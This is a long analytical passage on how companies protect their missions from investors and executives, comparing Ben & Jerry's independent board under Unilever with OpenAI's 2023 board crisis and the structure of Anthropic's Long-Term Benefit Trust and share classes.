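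These loose terms made sense in 2017, when OpenAI was a small charity whose leaders seemed to share the foundation's aims. Karnofsky also planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. If he did, he probably saw more of OpenAI's employees than Toner and McCauley did in 2023.

By then, investors could not vote anyone off the board, but any four of its six members could. Altman had tried to ease out D'Angelo and, by Toner's and McCauley's account, Toner as well. OpenAI's founders had protected the board from investors but done little to protect its independent members from the chief executive. A rule that only independent directors could remove an independent director would have helped.

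### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose founders used it to promote progressive causes, had such a rule. By 1999 its shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it. To win the deal, Unilever accepted an independent board that could overrule it on certain matters. Fried and Reiter know of no earlier case in which self-appointed guardians could override investors like this.

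Ben & Jerry's board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if most of the independent directors asked it to. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark or approving marketing in ways that damaged the brand. Unilever controlled the company's money and operations, and chose the chief executive after consulting the directors.

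The arrangement had no end date. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief for the independent directors' side in a later lawsuit, quotes Unilever's former chief counsel, Ronald Soiefer, as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

The arrangement mostly worked for two decades. The directors say they prevented the closure of a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and resisted cheaper ingredients. They sometimes considered suing Unilever, but the disputes stayed private.

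In July 2020, the Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories. The Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, went on selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate by location. On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

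The published statement also said that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, who answered to Unilever and whose staff ran the website, had added this without the directors' agreement. The board told NBC that the announcement didn't reflect its position.

Unilever bore most of the reaction. More than 30 US states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger, consumers in Israel and investors in the United States all sued.

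Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, according to Fried and Reiter. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, put the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the announcement, because Unilever published disappointing results in the same week and warned about rising costs. Its chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but by then a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK had also hurt his standing, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz had joined the board.

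In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger by making him the permanent owner of the business in Israel and the territories, under the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The directors, who had wanted to end his licence, sued a week later.

In the settlement that December, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights organisations that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years for Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grew them. But the two sides soon disputed these terms. Unilever refused Mittal's chosen charities, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable.

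That November the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza. They later accused it of also blocking statements about Donald Trump and removing Ben & Jerry's chief executive. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported that Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. In June 2025, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, saying the trustees had resisted an audit.

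Unilever had meanwhile decided to leave the ice cream business. It completed the separation in December 2025, moving Ben & Jerry's and its other ice cream brands into a new listed firm, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and keeping a 19.9 percent stake.

Magnum immediately changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to introduce a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which forced out Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors left, and that the two who remained had links to the parent company. The directors called it a purge, while Unilever called it a lawful application of the rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive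 phase* (2026). Mittal has also sued Unilever for defamation, alleging that it tried to intimidate her into leaving.

On 21 August 2026, federal judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the directors could not sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf because this was not among their powers, which were "limited and outlined exhaustively" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). They can still contest the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments on their own behalf.

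The directors' lawyers had warned in June that this reading would make the board's rights "illusory", because those rights would depend on Unilever policing itself. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction against breaches, but Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and chose its chief executive.

### Fried and Reiter's argument

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI failed in the same way. Critics usually worry that mission guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and staff will wear them down. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Their case has four steps:

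1. Guardians answer to nobody. They choose their own successors and investors can't replace them. Because "benefiting humanity" is so open-ended, the company can't design rewards for achieving it either.
2. Guardians can impose large losses on investors and bear little of the cost themselves.
3. People who face such losses fight back with whatever they have. Unilever made a deal with Zinger behind the directors' backs, and OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.
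4. The guardians lost both fights, so the mission suffered along with the investors. Ben & Jerry's ice cream will stay on sale in Israel indefinitely. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, while most of the guardians and some of the researchers most concerned about safety left.

Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble". They don't claim it always happens, and they say they don't know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society. Fried also told Gioino that he wasn't calling OpenAI's directors bad people. The paper discloses that Fried has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

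### What an override does

As a remedy, they prefer an override, a rule that lets a specified group of shareholders suspend, change or end a guardian's powers. They favour Anthropic's kind, in which a large majority of shareholders can change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent.

An override is meant to work mainly as a threat. Fried expects guardians to push the company in their direction and to "back off" if investors really object. He and Reiter also expect investors to hold back when humanity is truly at risk, partly because people would criticise them and governments might intervene.

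Suppose, using invented numbers, that voting out the guardians would cost investors $10 billion in bad publicity, lost staff and new regulation. If the guardians delay a model at a cost of $4 billion, investors will accept it. If the delay costs $30 billion, investors will vote the guardians out, so guardians who can foresee this won't order it. But if an alarming safety test becomes public, voting them out might cost investors $50 billion, and the guardians could then order the $30 billion delay.

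An override leaves guardians the least room to act when their evidence is confidential or hard to understand. OpenAI's directors were in that position in November 2023, with a case built on private conversations. Guardians have the most room when everyone can see the danger, but that is when the company needs them least.

The majority required for an override also matters. Shareholders with just over a third of the votes can block an override that needs two thirds, but just over a tenth is enough if it needs 90 percent, and founders who believe in the mission might hold that much between them. A high threshold protects guardians only while sympathetic shareholders keep their shares.

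Fried and Reiter accept that an override makes it more likely that guardians will do too little, and they warn regulators not to rely on companies to install strong guardians voluntarily. Fried also acknowledges that Anthropic's version is untested. He told Gioino that somebody might copy the structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.

It's unclear whether an override would have helped OpenAI. Microsoft held 49 percent of the operating company. If votes had followed ownership, a two-thirds rule would have let Microsoft remove the board with the support of other owners holding 18 percent. Knowing this, the directors might not have fired Altman. That would have spared investors a frightening week, but whether it would have served the mission depends on whether he deserved to be fired.

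### Two failures out of three

The paper rests on three companies, one of which hasn't had a crisis. Fried and Reiter leave out Hershey, which a trust controls, and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, though both are stable and have self-appointed guardians. The exclusion is reasonable because these guardians need profits to pay for a school and for medical research, so they rarely have a reason to fight other shareholders. Patagonia and Mozilla have guardians but no outside investors. That leaves a very small group, and Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before its public break with Unilever, longer than OpenAI has existed.

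The two failures also had different causes. Ben & Jerry's directors disagreed with the owner about policy, while OpenAI's directors had lost trust in their chief executive, as WilmerHale's review also found. A board elected by investors might also dismiss a chief executive it thought was misleading it. Fried and Reiter doubt that ordinary directors would have caused such a crisis. They may be right, but perhaps because ordinary directors would have sounded out the investors and prepared better.

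The evidence of harm to investors is mixed. OpenAI's investors came close to losing everything, but the delayed share sale went through within three months at nearly the planned price. Unilever's investors certainly suffered some harm, but nobody has separated it from the effects of the company's other troubles.

Whether the mission suffered depends on what would have happened otherwise. If OpenAI's directors had done nothing, Altman would still have been in charge. By acting, they lost their seats and a chance to influence him later. That loss is serious, but some of the seats were already at risk, and Sutskever might have left anyway. In Israel, Zinger would probably have kept selling under a renewed licence. The directors' action there made his position permanent, which is worse by their own standards, but it also won money for Palestinian farmers.

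Ben & Jerry's can also be read as a case of too little legal backing. The independent directors could appoint their colleagues and were hard to remove, but they had little other power. Their veto covered the chief executive's actions, so it didn't apply when Unilever itself made the deal with Zinger. In 2022 they alleged that Unilever had refused to pay them. Magnum rewrote the rules on who could serve, and a judge found that the directors couldn't sue on the company's behalf. With control over the bylaws, their own budget and a clear right to sue, they might have stopped the Zinger deal.

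Fried and Reiter respond convincingly that directors with all those rights would have continued the boycott, and Unilever would have kept losing money and customers over a decision it opposed. Stronger legal backing might have saved the mission, as the directors saw it, while leaving investors worse off.

The two sides also disagree about whether the boycott was part of the mission. Fried and Reiter say it wasn't, because the governing documents describe a "nonpartisan" mission and list priorities such as sustainability and philanthropy. The Foundation replies in its brief that the company had campaigned on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. The August ruling did not settle the question.

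### Entrenchment and accountability

Entrenching a seat or a power means preventing the people it constrains from removing or amending it. If investors can remove someone appointed to protect the mission, she will tend to give way when the mission costs them the most money, which is when it most needs defending. If nobody can remove her, she may misread the mission, neglect it or pursue a private cause, and she will choose successors who agree with her. Any structure that reduces one of these problems has to accept some of the other.

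The Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI cases suggest that giving directors some power can be worse than giving them very little or a lot. In both cases, the directors had enough power to start a fight with much stronger people but not enough to win it. Fried and Reiter would give guardians less power so that they don't start fights they will lose. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is large might prefer to give them more, including the right to sue and control over amendments. But even those powers would not have kept OpenAI's staff from leaving.

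A company could instead make guardians accountable to somebody other than investors, such as a court or an attorney general, who could remove them for neglecting the mission but not for costing shareholders money. Whoever has that power would have to judge what the mission requires, and might be busy, badly informed or under political pressure.

Drafters could also give guardians a narrower job. A board that may only stop the release of a model that fails a specified safety test is easier to hold to its purpose than one charged with a "social mission", and investors can estimate in advance what it might cost them. But such a board could not act on a danger the test doesn't measure, or against a chief executive who misleads it about the results.

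## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic had already decided how far to protect its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the guardian of its mission, from investors. Anthropic announced the Trust that September and had been developing the idea since its founding. Its first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company searched for trustees and had lawyers and law professors look for weaknesses in the design.

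So the Trust was not a response to OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Altman, although critics have since judged it by that example. Anthropic made its biggest governance change in 2026, when it prepared to list its shares and gave its co-founders a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, gave way to pressure from their own staff and to Microsoft's offer to hire those employees.

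### A different kind of shareholder

Anthropic's argument for the Trust starts from the fact that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. Customers, workers and suppliers can at least bargain with a company, but the general public has no way to charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic thought AI might create unusually large risks of this kind, including "fundamental threats to humanity". Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh such risks against profit, but that status doesn't make them accountable to the people at risk.

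Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a shareholder that would look after the public's interests. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The trustees must use this power to see that the company balances its shareholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events, and did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reasons to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks and didn't put being first to market above everything else.

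The Trust's power grew in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe the plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust would start with one of the board's five seats, then get a second and a third as time passed or Anthropic raised money. Investors from the latest funding round onwards got a seat of their own at the same time.

Anthropic's charter gave the Trust a third board seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition was met early enough to bring the date forward, and according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch based on the charter obtained from the State of Delaware, the Trust could elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from November.

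The board picked the first five trustees, but the trustees choose their own successors. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive but don't need their agreement. Each term lasts one year so that trustees regularly have to satisfy their colleagues.

Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the expense or effort would be clearly unreasonable. This right to information is better than what Toner and McCauley had in practice, since they depended heavily on what Altman chose to tell them. But it is only useful if trustees know what to request. A trustee wouldn't have asked about an unreviewed test of GPT-4 in India, for example, without first hearing that there had been one.

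The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business, but this right does not include a veto. Under the charter that AI Lab Watch obtained, Anthropic had to give the Trust only five calendar days' notice of a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the voting power.

### Changing the rules without the trustees

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend it to others. It wanted the Trust to survive attempts to get around it "while the stakes are high", but it also thought a new design was unlikely to be right at the first attempt. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the arrangement:

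- The trustees and the shareholders agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors agree on one, but only until the Trust can elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees would be making a deal with people they had chosen themselves.
- A large enough majority of shareholders approves a change, and the trustees' consent is unnecessary.

The last of these is the override that Fried and Reiter admire. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" and planned to raise the required majority as the Trust's power grew, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. In 2023, Anthropic didn't say how large the majority had to be.

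AI Lab Watch found another obstacle in the charter. Changing the provisions that protect the Trust required both a special shareholder vote and the support of at least 75 percent of the board, which means four directors on a board of five. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of its own choices would have to vote to weaken it, and the trustees could remove a director they suspected of planning to do so. The trustees might therefore have been able to block a charter amendment even though it didn't formally require their consent.

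This protected only the charter, but the trustees' rights also depend on the Trust Agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published. AI Lab Watch suspected that most of the shareholders' power over the Trust came from that agreement.

### Was the Trust powerless?

The same author had already made the best-known case against the Trust in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written after OpenAI's crisis. The argument runs like this:

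1. Shareholders can change or abolish the Trust without its consent, and the public doesn't know how many of them it takes.
2. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach the threshold easily.
3. Trustees who know this will avoid doing anything that investors strongly dislike, so the investors may never need to use their power.
4. Anthropic could easily publish the numbers. It hasn't, which suggests that they would look bad.

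The author complained that Anthropic took credit for the Trust while withholding the information people needed to judge it. The author did not claim that the Trust should be as strong as possible, and accepted that some other group might need power over it.

Commenters mostly objected to the word "powerless". One argued that the word should apply only if investors could trivially stop the Trust from doing its job, for example with a simple majority, and put the chance that they could below 5 percent. Having limited powers is different from having none. The author replied that investors could still "hold an axe over the Trust".

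The discussion then turned to OpenAI. Another commenter thought its board had been "effectively powerless" to remove Altman, whatever its legal rights. The first replied that the removal might well have worked in slightly different circumstances, and that prediction markets had often put the chance of Altman's quick return well below 50 percent during the crisis. That isn't strong evidence because, as the other commenter pointed out, the odds reflect how little the bettors knew. If Microsoft and the staff were always going to win, bettors who didn't know it would still have given the board a chance.

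The fourth step is the weakest. One reply suggested that Anthropic might be hiding strong protections because investors who had just watched OpenAI's crisis would dislike them. The author doubted this, since Anthropic sometimes boasted of the Trust's independence. But a company can benefit from a general reputation for independence and still prefer not to show investors the clause that lets four or five outsiders choose most of its board.

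The author also worried that the company and large, long-standing shareholders could "enforce" the Trust, while the trustees apparently could not. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue neglectful trustees, so someone else has to be able to. Commenters thought the power was probably meant to stop trustees from departing from the Trust's purpose, but were less sure whether it could also be used to dissolve the Trust.

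At least by the time of Anthropic's listing, its founders were a greater concern than Amazon and Google, because the founders have the votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google hold 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic's stock, before counting extra shares sold by the underwriters, and that all of it is in a class with no vote on general matters.

### Five classes of shares

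Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq in November. It expected to net about $117 billion from the sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | Yes | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total between them |
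| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Electing and removing a majority of directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | No | General matters, with 50.1% of the total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. This lets Amazon sell its stake at full value without giving it a vote.

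The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of the total votes. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic can therefore sell as many new Class A shares as it likes without reducing the founders' majority.

The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of the seven, including some stock options, or about 1.7 billion in total. Each founder's holding was worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If the founders vote together, their share of the general vote is therefore higher than 50.1 percent.

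The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live* that each of the seven has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can control it. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the way Class A shareholders voted, which is the only case in which public investors would have the final say.

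Special founder shares are common in technology companies, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compared Anthropic's share classes with those at the New York Times. Anthropic is unusual in combining founder shares with a trust that elects directors. The founders' vote elects three of its seven directors, and the Trust elects the other four, a right Zinner says it has had since February 2026. Together, the founders and the Trust can fill the whole board without any votes from public shareholders.

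One of the Trust's four board seats needs an additional approval. The Trust has a majority of only one, so a refusal would leave it with three directors of its own choosing and no majority.

In the filing, Anthropic justified the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, so they have less to gain personally from a higher share price than most founders do. But a founder with $20 billion in equity would still keep $4 billion, and founders can have strong reasons besides money to stay in charge.

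### A "controlled company"

Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements for independent directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), it has this status because of the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the board's nominating and corporate governance committee.

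The Trust, a body of outsiders created to make Anthropic more accountable, is also the reason a founder can sit on a committee that would otherwise consist of independent directors. Zinner adds that the trustees must give this committee advance notice when they choose a new trustee. The committee can't reject the choice, but a company executive will hear of it early enough to argue against it.

Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, don't work for Anthropic. Because the board's chair, Daniela Amodei, isn't independent, Anthropic needs a lead independent director, who usually speaks for the independent directors. Reed Hastings holds that role.

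### Who can override the Trust now

In May 2026, before the listing, Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's mainly because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust's control, according to Fortune's summary of their paper. Five months later, after reading the registration statement, Zvi wrote that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust.

Both can be right, because Anthropic's share structure changed in between. Everyone except the founders' company now has a combined 49.9 percent of the general vote, so no supermajority of that vote is possible without the Class F share. Under a rule that requires a supermajority, public investors couldn't override the Trust by themselves even if they all agreed.

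On Zvi's reading, the founders can't do it alone either and need the employees to join them. Employees other than the co-founders vote through Class E, which has no financial value and exists only for limited purposes. Zvi reports that employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so an engineer who has pledged most of her stock would have far more say than a colleague who has pledged none.

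It is clearer who the parties to this override are than what percentage of votes they need, and the strength of the override depends on that percentage. If a bare majority of Class E votes is enough, a popular chief executive might win that majority in a day. If the founders need 80 percent, a minority of committed employees could protect the Trust.

The change makes it harder for investors to override the Trust, but leaves the Trust more exposed to the people who run the company. Fried wanted an override so that guardians who imposed large losses would "back off". Investors could make that threat before the listing, but now they would have to persuade the founders to use the override for them. This should reassure anyone who thinks that pressure for profit comes mainly from outside shareholders. But the Trust elects the board that supervises Dario Amodei, who is both the chief executive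 and one of the founders whose votes could end the Trust's powers.

Weighting employees' votes by their charitable pledges is a clever response to the problem *Amoral Drift* described. OpenAI's staff had a large share sale to protect when they demanded Altman's return. Anthropic's most powerful employee voters would have the least personal money at stake relative to what they own. They might still side with the founders out of loyalty, or because their pledged shares would be worth less to the charities they care about if Anthropic collapsed.

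### November 2023 at Anthropic

Suppose that in 2027 some of Anthropic's directors believe the chief executive has repeatedly misled them about safety reviews, as OpenAI's directors believed of Altman. How would an attempt to remove the chief executive unfold?

Four of the seven directors could dismiss Anthropic's CEO, assuming the board decides by simple majority. The three directors elected by the founders' vote would probably oppose his dismissal, and he could be one of them. If they did, all four directors chosen by the Trust would have to agree. OpenAI's board also needed four votes to remove Altman and got exactly four.

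The trustees couldn't dismiss Anthropic's CEO themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can act only through the directors they elect and remove. But if a director changed sides under pressure, the trustees could remove that director the same afternoon and elect a replacement, unless the director held the one seat that needs additional approval. OpenAI had no outside body that could replace Sutskever with someone steadier when he reversed himself.

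If the trustees gave in to a staff revolt, they could also use the same power to replace the four directors with people willing to bring the chief executive back. With four members, as it had at the time of the listing, the Trust would presumably need three of them to agree.

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | Anthropic after its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to dismiss the chief executive | Four of six directors | Four of seven directors |
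| Who can replace a director who wavers | The other directors | The trustees for four seats, the founders for three |
| Who can formally reverse the dismissal | The directors | The directors, the trustees by changing the directors, or the founders and employees by overriding the Trust |
| Who can reverse it informally | Staff with an offer from Microsoft | Staff with an offer from any rival |

The founders' three seats wouldn't give them a majority. They couldn't outnumber the Trust's directors by creating new seats, because under the new structure those directors must hold a majority of authorised seats. To control the board, the founders would have to win over the trustees or join with the employees to override them.

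Four of the seven founders would have to agree to that. A dismissed chief executive who kept his vote in Founder LLC would have his own vote and probably his sister's, so he would need two of the other five. But only a "continuing founder" has a vote. If dismissal ended that status, six would remain, and he would need four of them. If they split three to three, the Class F votes would generally follow the public shareholders.

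Shareholders would probably need longer to override the Trust than OpenAI's whole crisis lasted, since OpenAI's directors gave up within five days. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting. Shareholders can act faster by written consent, unless the company's charter forbids it, but they would still have to agree on the terms and collect signatures.

Employees could resign much sooner than that. Anthropic had about 5,300 of them in September 2026, according to Zvi, roughly seven times as many as OpenAI had in 2023, so hiring nearly all of them in a weekend would be much harder. But if a rival hired only the few hundred people who train the models, Anthropic's directors would face much the same choice as OpenAI's did.

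Anthropic is less dependent on any one supplier than OpenAI, which relied overwhelmingly on Microsoft. Anthropic's cloud contracts commit it to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. Zinner found that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, but noted that this doesn't show any of them has used those rights to apply pressure.

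The listing adds a new pressure, because Anthropic's employees would see the price of their shares fall within minutes of a chief executive's removal. OpenAI's employees had to guess what Altman's removal would do to a share sale two weeks away. A listed company must also report a chief executive's departure to regulators within four business days, but it doesn't have to give the board's reasons, so the rule wouldn't prevent directors from repeating the old OpenAI board's failure to explain its decision.

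The Trust might help most with explaining a decision to remove the CEO. Most of OpenAI's staff hardly knew the three outside directors, and nobody independent could vouch for the evidence. Anthropic's directors could use the Trust's right to information to show their evidence to the trustees in confidence. Four trustees with no shares in the company could then tell staff that they had read the evidence and supported the decision. Engineers who doubted the decision would probably find a trustee such as Ben Bernanke more convincing than a brief statement about the CEO's candour, like the one OpenAI's board gave.

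That works only if the trustees are ready, which holding Class T shares does not ensure. Before the announcement, they would need to have seen the evidence, agreed on what to say, and decided how long they would hold out if people began to resign.

### After the founders

The founders' special Class F share will end once most of the co-founders have left. The Standard reports that the board will then split into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, with shareholders voting on only one group each year. Companies once used such staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors. Large American companies have mostly given up staggered boards this century.

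According to Zvi, the Class E shares will expire at the same time. If overriding the Trust requires the votes of both the founders and the employees, both groups will lose those votes at once. Zvi concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic after enough of the founders leave. The trustees would then be much harder to constrain than they are today, and nobody can know who they will be.

Staggered board terms could also weaken the Trust's power over directors. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The Trust's ability to replace a wavering director would then depend on whether the charter allows removal without cause.

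Anthropic has also planned for someone not bound by its mission getting hold of the Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, The Standard reports. This safeguard is weak because the directors of a public benefit corporation have wide freedom in balancing their duties, and whoever held the Class T stock would choose most of Anthropic's directors.

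### What the Trust has done

The Trust's visible actions have been to appoint directors and replace all of its original members except its chair, Neil Buddy Shah. When Anthropic announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment as a trustee, it said the Trust also advises the board and the company's leaders on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. Anthropic quoted Shah, who explained Cuéllar's value by citing geopolitical competition and the spread of AI through governments. When Anthropic described the Trust's role in 2023, its example was checking models for catastrophic risks.

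The Trust was slow to use its main power. It could elect a majority of the board from November 2024, if AI Lab Watch read the charter correctly, but Anthropic didn't announce that Trust appointees had become a majority until April 2026, about 17 months later. That majority lasted five weeks before Jay Kreps, one of the appointees, left on 22 May. While his seat was vacant, the Trust's appointees were three of the six directors and couldn't outvote the others.

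The Trust was also slow to fill its own vacancies. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, and for a while three people held all the Trust's powers.

There may be innocent reasons for this. Good directors and trustees are hard to recruit, and the Trust's power to fill the seats may influence the founders even if it goes unused. But if the Trust needs a majority in an emergency, it should have one before the emergency starts, because finding a director takes months and OpenAI's crisis lasted five days.

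The Trust's hardest test so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change concerned whether the company would put safety ahead of keeping up with competitors, which was very close to an example Anthropic had given in 2023 of the Trust's business.

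The trustees had no vote on the change. According to Popular AI, Anthropic says in its registration statement that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could advise the board and, afterwards, change its membership. In February, Trust appointees weren't yet a majority of the board, so they couldn't have stopped the new policy by themselves even if all of them had opposed it.

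Whatever the trustees advised, Anthropic has kept to the same position. Zvi reads its October filing as a refusal to slow down alone, on the grounds that any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. The trustees may agree, as there is a respectable argument that a careful company achieves little by stopping while less careful ones carry on, and Anthropic's founders have long held that it must stay at the frontier to influence the others. Or the trustees may disagree but have decided that the issue wasn't worth a fight with the founders. They advise in private, so outsiders can't tell which is true.

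## OpenAI's board and Foundation since the crisis

Anthropic created a new body to guard its mission, while OpenAI already had one in the nonprofit whose directors had dismissed Altman. OpenAI spent the next two years working out how much power the nonprofit should keep. When it announced Altman's return, OpenAI promised a review of the events and better governance that users, staff and partners could trust.

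### The measures of March 2024

When the review ended in March 2024, OpenAI gave Altman back his board seat and announced governance changes on the same day. It adopted new governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up a hotline for anonymous reports from employees and contractors, and created more board committees, including one for mission and strategy.

The hotline is the most direct response to what went wrong in 2023, because it gives people like Sutskever and Murati a safer way to reach the board. But the old board's bigger failure was not checking the accusations it received, and anonymous accusations are harder to check. OpenAI also didn't say who would read the reports, which matters a lot if the complaint is about the chief executive.

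OpenAI announced the conflict policy without disclosing its terms, so outsiders can't judge how strict it is. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* noted that D'Angelo's company, Quora, and Taylor's new startup, Sierra, both ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology. In 2023, Brockman had argued that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director caused confusion. A year later, OpenAI had two directors in that position, including Taylor, the chair.

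OpenAI did not announce any procedure for investigating or dismissing a chief executive, though the review had criticised the old board for acting without a full inquiry or notice to key people. The new guidelines may cover this. If they don't, a future board that loses trust in Altman will have to improvise, as the last one did.

### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led the committee. Morris (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman had dismantled the company's AI safety team only weeks earlier.

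Altman's membership undermined the committee's purpose, because a committee he helped lead was ill-suited to catching the kind of misreporting McCauley had accused him of.

After its 90 days, the committee recommended a change. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board with authority to delay model launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*). Altman left the committee, and Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone.

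This change addressed a gap, because in 2023 no outside director had the job of checking which models had passed review. Kolter could also understand the evidence.

Kolter's committee has a very broad job for four part-time directors, though. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), he said it covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

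### The plan to end nonprofit control

Meanwhile, OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control of the company. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's removal and return set off the effort to restructure. This is plausible, because investors had just learned that a board they couldn't vote out could dismiss the chief executive without warning. But OpenAI also needed huge amounts of capital and might have restructured anyway.

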